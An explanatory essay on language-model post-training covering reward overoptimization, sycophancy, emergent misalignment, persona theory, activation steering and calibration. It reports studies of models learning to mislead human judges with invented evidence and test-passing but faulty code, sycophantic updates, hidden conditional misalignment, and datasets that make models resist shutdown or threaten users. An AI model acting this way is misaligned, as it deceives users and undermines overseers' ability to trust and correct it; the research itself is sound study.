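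DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Persuasive and flattering answers

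The gold standard in Gao and colleagues' experiment was right by definition, but human judges can be wrong, and a model can then score well by persuading them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people recruited online judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

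Training raised the share of answers that judges approved by 6 to 9 percentage points on reading and 14 points on programming, but the share of correct answers barely increased. Training with a reward model built for the reading task raised the share of wrong answers that judges accepted from 41% to 65%. With a general reward model, trained on people's choices between chatbot answers, that share rose from 47% to 70%.

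Judges' comments suggested how this happened. The reading model had learned to support wrong choices with invented or selective evidence. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' simple tests but failed others. The exact figures may not apply to current assistants, because the models had only 7 billion parameters and the judges had little time. But most users also have little time, and nobody had trained the models to mislead.

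Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is a similar failure. The assistant might agree with a mistaken belief or praise weak work. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that preference training can increase sycophancy, with models adjusting their confidence to match what a user believes. A likely reason is that people enjoy agreement, so some choose agreeable answers, and a reward model trained on their choices gives such answers high scores.

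OpenAI released a strongly sycophantic model by accident. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon shared examples of the model praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

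The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update on the basis of the good results. The company's account is a diagnosis, not an experimental result, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings alone contributed. It is consistent with Wen and colleagues' results, since the people whose approval counted would have had trouble noticing sycophancy in a single pleasant reply.

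### Scoring that pays for guessing

In the invented example, "I don't know" had the lowest reward, and real scoring often has a similar effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models keep making things up partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model gets the best expected score by always guessing.

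Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks rather than adding separate tests for hallucination. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" still scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

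Giving partial credit can still penalize a model for admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) found that the rubric for WildBench, which grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, could score "I don't know" below a reply with minor hallucinations. Preference judges may well have the same bias, since an answer that admits ignorance looks less helpful than one that doesn't, at least until someone checks the facts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report worse calibration after post-training, even where accuracy improves, as such a bias would lead one to expect.

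### Rewards from automatic checks

A verifiable reward is typically 1 if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists valid proofs, satisfied constraints and simulator scores.

A common training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the program computes for each attempt

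advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program applies an attempt's advantage to every word in it, including the working, although it checked only the final answer.

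Türkoğlu recounts the best-known early result, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can also improve its reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this for a simplified version of GRPO, assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 20%, and the model writes equal numbers of each. The average reward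 is 0.55, which sound attempts usually exceed and flawed ones usually don't. But a flawed attempt that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a proper solution. When Wen, Liu and colleagues ran the training, the model learned to answer nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

### New abilities or more frequent ones?

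Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the argument is about pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on a single attempt. After training, it has an 80% chance on nine of them and no chance on the tenth. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, a large improvement for anyone using it. But its pass@256 has fallen from practically 100% to 90%, because the base model would almost certainly solve all ten problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model would never solve the tenth.

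Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the models they started from (base models in mathematics, tuned models in programming and image tasks) caught up and often overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what this training can achieve. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve.

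Wen, Liu and colleagues replied that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. They therefore counted a correct answer only if an AI judge found the reasoning correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets and absent on the science and mathematics set.

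But luck can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is unlikely to pass every test by chance. They also read some of the base models' working and found that, for 24 of 25 hard grade-school problems a base model had solved, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. They checked only a handful of AIME problems, so luck is harder to rule out there.

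Another reply is that these experiments were a poor test for new abilities, because base models have already seen so much mathematics. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic stories that needed 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Further training with rewards never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. But training with rewards on problems that needed 11 to 14 operations raised it on those and on problems that needed 15 to 20, by up to 42 points. Training on problems that were far too hard for the model helped little.

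Such hard problems are of so little use because of how the advantage is calculated. If every attempt in a group fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by first training the model on 20 problems it rarely or never solved, using a stronger model's solutions. After three rounds of this followed by reinforcement learning, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas ordinary training with rewards had lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the stronger model's solutions, so this result supports combining the two methods more than using rewards alone.

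Researchers also disagree about whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved larger puzzles with solution patterns they had not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that rewards could extend a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen worked two-part examples. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), rewards made two-step combinations more frequent but did not detectably improve performance on combinations of three or four steps.

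*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In this account, rewards help when the starting model can already perform each step separately and sometimes produces a complete solution. Training then makes complete solutions more frequent. If the model can perform the steps but almost never combines them, training may not help until the model has learned from some examples of how to do so. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that performed every step reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training.

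This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. It also fits the β objective's solution, which multiplies each answer's old probability, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays there. In practice, one chance in a billion is no better than zero, since no practical number of attempts would find the answer. But a model that learns to solve slightly harder problems can then solve some that were previously out of reach, so long training might take it well beyond its starting point. Most of the open experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and we can't tell from them how far the largest developers' much bigger training runs go.

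A large gain in accuracy can come from changing a few of a model's word choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a 4-billion-parameter base model write AIME solutions and replaced its next word with the trained model's choice only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but needed help at a few key points.

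For someone who asks a question once, the dispute matters less than it might seem. An ability that appears in one of two hundred attempts is of little use unless the user can recognize the right answer. Raising its frequency to four in five changes what the assistant can be used for, even if a researcher would say the base model already had the ability.

### Why checkable tasks benefit most

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training with verifiable rewards as confined to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. A program can easily check millions of attempts at these tasks, and a correct final number stays correct however long training runs. A reward model, however, becomes less reliable as the answers move away from those it was trained on. Developers can therefore optimize much harder on checkable tasks before the score stops measuring what they want. Türkoğlu notes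 that DeepSeek's researchers named tasks without reliable evaluation as an open problem.

The gains don't automatically carry over to related tasks. Wen, Liu and colleagues suggest that their model failed to improve on the science and mathematics set because it was trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, while many of the test questions were about physics or needed less rigid answers.

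Checks can also be incomplete. The misleading programs in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues came from rewarding a model for passing only the two simplest tests, which the researchers had chosen to imitate how people check code. More thorough tests reduce this problem. Checking the steps as well as the result can also help. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this made their models less likely to reach correct answers through incorrect steps, but they could check the steps because they had generated every problem themselves and knew how to solve it correctly.

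No program can check whether career advice is good or a summary of a quarrel is fair. For such tasks, developers still rely on preferences from people or from models that apply written principles, and these judges may like a confident answer that is wrong. An assistant's record in competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its advice, even though it writes equally fluently about both.

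## How a trained trait spreads to unrelated behaviour

A model uses the same parameters for every reply, so training aimed at one kind of conversation can change how it behaves in others. The developer may not notice these changes unless someone checks those other conversations.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking ChatGPT's replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

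GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other conversations.

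The instructions explain part of this, but mentions had also been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. One reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin", which nobody had intended.

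OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, creature words also became more common in samples without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them.

Reusing the model's outputs can spread such a habit further. Training rewards a playful answer that happens to contain a goblin, and the model then writes more answers like it. Some of those become examples for instruction tuning, which makes the word more likely still. When OpenAI searched the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, and also a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

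OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The model never had a Nerdy option, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy conversations. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

A trait can spread through training data that doesn't visibly express it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that earlier training had made prone to harmful answers. Researchers had it write sequences of numbers, then removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it give harmful answers. A developer who trains a model on another model's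 outputs therefore can't rely on a word filter to keep out the first model's traits.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known side effect of this kind is broad misalignment, which is far more serious than a verbal tic. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, recommending illegal acts, praising Nazi ideology and asserting that AIs should enslave humans.

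The researchers asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. They counted 20% of its answers as misaligned, which here means harmful, and none of the original GPT-4o's. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later model, the share was about 50%. They call the effect emergent misalignment.

The trained model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. The researchers also trained models to stop refusing, and those models complied with such requests but did not show the broad misbehavior. The effect doesn't require post-training, since a base model trained on the same insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the researchers put their questions in a coding format.

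The most informative control kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Training on these examples produced no similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the intent an answer implies. Writing insecure code implies carelessness or malice when nobody asked for it, but not when a teacher requested it for a lesson.

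A defense called inoculation prompting uses the same idea. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behavior looks requested or acceptable, then removes the instruction when deploying the model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls this the leading defense against emergent misalignment, but notes that the misbehavior returns when the prompt includes the instruction or a paraphrase of it.

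Later tests also weakened the reassuring result about legitimate requests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, again trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had asked for, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When they added a note to the same questions about preparing class materials for "legitimate purposes", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

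Diluting the bad data can hide the problem in the same way. After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, less than 0.4% of its answers to the plain questions were misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues told it to format its replies as a Python string, the share was 22.3%. Training on helpful answers afterwards worked much better. When they trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful answers, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned in the coding format and about 0.1% without it.

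These datasets are artificial, and a model's answer about ruling the world may be a poor predictor of the harm it would do in practice. But a real training set can easily contain a small share of bad examples among many good ones. Good results on standard tests are then weak evidence that the bad examples had no effect, because the tests may contain nothing like them.

### Warmth and accuracy

Side effects can also come from traits that developers want. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 conversations donated by ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations.

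The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for model and task, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm models were also more sycophantic, with a gap of 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

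This would not have shown up on common benchmarks. On MMLU and grade-school mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

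Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this leaves out the most important control, which is training on the same kind of conversations without changing their tone. They ran this control on three other models with 15,870 conversations, and training on the unedited replies harmed performance about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. A Llama model's grade-school mathematics score fell from 39% to 25% with unedited replies but rose to 41% with warm ones. Its score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either.

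The researchers blame a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single factual questions. When they trained the same model on 4,803 warm examples written for the kinds of task in the tests, its score on misconceptions stayed at 74% and its mathematics score fell by only one point.

However, their results do not fully support their conclusion that warmth is not the root cause. They also used MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it states elsewhere. With the task-matched data, the three models trained to be warm everywhere scored 9 to 23 points lower on MASK than before training, and 7 to 29 points lower than models trained to vary their tone with the task. Most likely, poorly matched data causes much of the damage and uniform warmth adds to it, especially where honesty requires disagreeing with someone.

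*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to prioritize accuracy made all eight less sycophantic but made seven of them worse at acknowledging users' feelings. The experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show what training for accuracy would do.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, offers a single explanation for many of these results. Pretraining text contains all kinds of people and fictional characters, and a model has to learn how they behave to predict what each will say next. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the assistant persona. On this view, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

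A strict version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about the character, in line with Bayes' rule:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant is a careful programmer with probability 0.90, a careless one with probability 0.09 and a malicious one with probability 0.01. Given an ordinary coding request, these characters write insecure code 1%, 30% and 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.009, 0.027 and 0.009, so after one insecure example the probabilities become 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. After a second, the careless and malicious characters are each at about 0.50, and each further example makes the malicious one more likely. A malicious character would presumably give bad medical advice too. But if the user asks for insecure code, all three characters are about equally likely to provide it,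 so the probabilities hardly change.

Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, but it shows how identical code can have such different effects. They also cite other odd results that fit it. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to give the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the nineteenth century. Researchers also trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. The model responded in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

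There is similar evidence from pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

If a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it has none would reward a lie, which might make it more willing to lie in other situations. The developer can avoid this risk by training it to say that it can't share its instructions.

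A change of character explains some of the cases in this section better than others. It explains the warmth case fairly well, since people who want to seem kind often soften the truth, as Ibrahim and colleagues note. The goblins can be explained without one, because the reward may just have made a few words more likely everywhere. The hidden misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found suggests that a model can learn several characters, which they call "conditional personas", and that details of the prompt determine which one appears.

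### Looking for the character inside the network

If the account is right, researchers should be able to find traces of these characters in a network's internal activity. Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, sets out a common method. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect activations from replies that show a trait and from replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

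v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activation space. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait almost in proportion to the multiple.

Anthropic describes a study that mapped whole characters in a similar way. The researchers prompted three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 characters, and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, roles such as consultant, analyst and evaluator were at one end, and ghost, hermit and leviathan were at the other. The trained assistant was near the consultant end, so the researchers named the direction the Assistant Axis.

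The base versions of some of these models also had a very similar axis, which was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. This is what the persona account predicts. Post-training seems to have placed the assistant among personas that the model had already learned in pretraining.

The axis also affects behavior. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models became more willing to take on other identities, and some invented human backstories and new names. Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. In simulated chats, models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code but drifted steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the nature of AI. In one such chat, a Llama model gradually took the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged thoughts of self-harm.

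The researchers prevented this with activation capping, which Lambert writes as

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the current activation, v now points toward the assistant end of the axis, and ⟨h, v⟩ measures how assistant-like the activation is. If ⟨h, v⟩ is below the floor τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise h stays the same. Capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to prompts that try to use role-play to get around safeguards, without reducing scores on capability tests.

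Marks and colleagues cite similar evidence for emergent misalignment. Work on misaligned versions of GPT-4o found a "toxic persona" pattern in their activations. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the pattern makes misaligned answers more common, and weakening it makes them less common. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may be somewhat lopsided, because patterns left over from pretraining could be easier to recognize than any that post-training creates from scratch.

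### Mistakes no person would make

Assistants that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A knowledgeable human character wouldn't make these mistakes, so they seem to count against the persona account.

Marks and colleagues answer with an analogy. If a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. Either way, the author is trying to write a believable character. Similarly, a model may be producing the most knowledgeable assistant it can but be unable to compare two decimals reliably. The assistant character can therefore have human-like intentions even though the model doesn't carry them out in a human-like way.

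They explain a stranger case in a similar way. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, but began its reply by denying it, then apologized and corrected itself. Their best guess is that the model had learned two conflicting ideas of the assistant, one that answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and one that is helpful and knows the answer.

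This reply is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. If human-like behaviour supports the account and inhuman mistakes are attributed to the network's limits, few observations could count against it. The reply also limits what the account can predict. If we know that the assistant persona is a conscientious expert, we can expect a serious attempt at a calculation, but we still can't tell whether the result will be right.

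Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the persona explains. In one of their experiments, a trained preference showed up outside the assistant's replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose the next task. Heads meant a problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

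### Predicting side effects from the data

So far, researchers have mostly explained these effects after seeing them, but developers would rather know what a dataset will do before they train on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent case: Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data about business skills and found after release that the data had made the model more dishonest.

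Researchers knew of only a few dozen examples, so the team built an automated search for more. It looked for datasets of about 150 requests and answers that resemble ordinary training data but make a model more likely to behave in some unexpected way, such as threatening users or resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviors. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried, the largest of which had 14 billion.

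Then 21 machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. Most datasets caused more than one, so Ye and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named any behavior the dataset caused. They also scored the answers more strictly, accepting only the behavior that the search had aimed for.

| Answers that count as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
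|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The first row overstates how well both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol did. About 67% of these datasets made a model more likely to resist shutdown, so always guessing "more likely" would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol usually made that guess when it missed the intended behavior. But it also led by a wide margin in the second row, where that guess wouldn't help much, so it does seem better than people at reading such data.

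The effects of these datasets are harder to predict than those of most datasets, because the search favored ones that other models had failed to predict. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each. However, they chose from a list of eight behaviors, which made their task easier than that of a developer, who has no such list. Even a very good forecaster would miss some effects, because training the same model on the same data a second time did not always reproduce them.

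## Comparing the assistant with its base model

To find out what post-training did, researchers give the same questions to a base model and the assistant made from it, then compare the answers. The answers can differ for several reasons, because the assistant has usually gone through two or three kinds of training and normally receives its questions inside a chat template. To separate these effects, careful studies test the model after each stage of training and also test the assistant with the plain prompt that the base model gets.

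Few developers release the models needed for this comparison. The OLMo 2 and Apertus teams publish a copy of the model after each training stage, but many companies release only the finished assistant. Nearly all direct comparisons therefore use open models with at most 80 billion parameters, and many of their base versions had already been trained on some instruction data.

### Calibration error

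A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probability that the model gives to its chosen letter as its confidence. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy. This is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

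Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. One that guesses at random among four options, with 25% confidence each time, has an expected calibration error of zero. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

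Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven base models with their official assistants on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Four of the pairs were:

| Model | Base accuracy | Assistant accuracy | Base error | Assistant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
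| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by at most three points in any of the seven pairs, while the calibration error rose at least fivefold, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. If all of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma assistant's calibration error is overconfidence, the assistant was about 96% confident on average and right less than half the time. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% before post-training to over 90% after it.

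### Why base models are calibrated

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains a base model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, as a by-product of next-word prediction. Suppose that whenever a model is 70% confident in an answer, it is right only 60% of the time. Reducing its confidence in those cases to 60% would lower its loss, from an average of 0.696 to 0.673 if each question has two possible answers. Pretraining reduces this same loss, so it should make such an easy improvement.

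Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. They don't fully prove that pretraining finds all the easy improvements, but they prove weaker claims and provide a good deal of experimental evidence.

The argument holds only if the model can roughly predict its answer before it starts writing. A model can say "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so to become less confident in Paris it has to adjust the probabilities of its first word. Predicting the answer this early is plausible for a capital city but not for a long calculation, so the theory implies calibration for short answers but not necessarily for answers that follow written-out reasoning. It also gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained on preferences or rewards, since that training doesn't minimize the next-word loss.

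To test this, the team sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 such tests, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were almost always well calibrated, and small ones were as good as large ones. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, for example, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of the sample was often much less than 100%. Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

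### Which kind of training does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The instruction-tuned version was still fairly well calibrated, but the version that was then trained with DPO was not. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant on the same data with different methods. Instruction tuning gave a calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. Reinforcement learning gave 0.135 and 0.809, and DPO's AUROC was lower still, at 0.785. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model's average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88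 to above 0.98, and it became overconfident even in wrong answers.

In principle, reinforcement learning could favor attempts that end with a suitable level of confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found hardly any such attempts in samples from base models, which almost always gave their final decision a high probability. Training therefore had almost no suitable attempts to reinforce.

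*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), however, found that tuning on general instruction data could make models considerably worse calibrated on exam questions in various languages. The results probably differ because the training examples in *Know When You're Wrong* covered the same tasks as the tests, whereas general instruction data looks little like an exam. The next-word loss favors calibration only on text similar to the training data.

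The general pattern also has exceptions. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration on five datasets of individual people's choices and judgments. The Gemma and Qwen assistants were worse calibrated than their base models on all five, but the Llama 3.1 8B assistant was better calibrated than its base model on four.

### More confidence in its own answers

The chat template might be to blame for some of this, since most earlier tests had used it only with the assistants. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU in three ways. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the assistants with the base models' plain prompt and 0.22 for the assistants with the chat template. The training therefore accounts for most of the increase.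 (These figures cover the model's confidence in all four options, so they aren't directly comparable with those for MMLU-Pro.)

The researchers then showed each model a question with one of the possible answers and asked whether the answer was correct. In half of the tests the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and in the other half it appeared in the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. This happened with both wrong and right answers. The result is slightly surprising, because one might expect a sycophantic model to trust the user's answer more.

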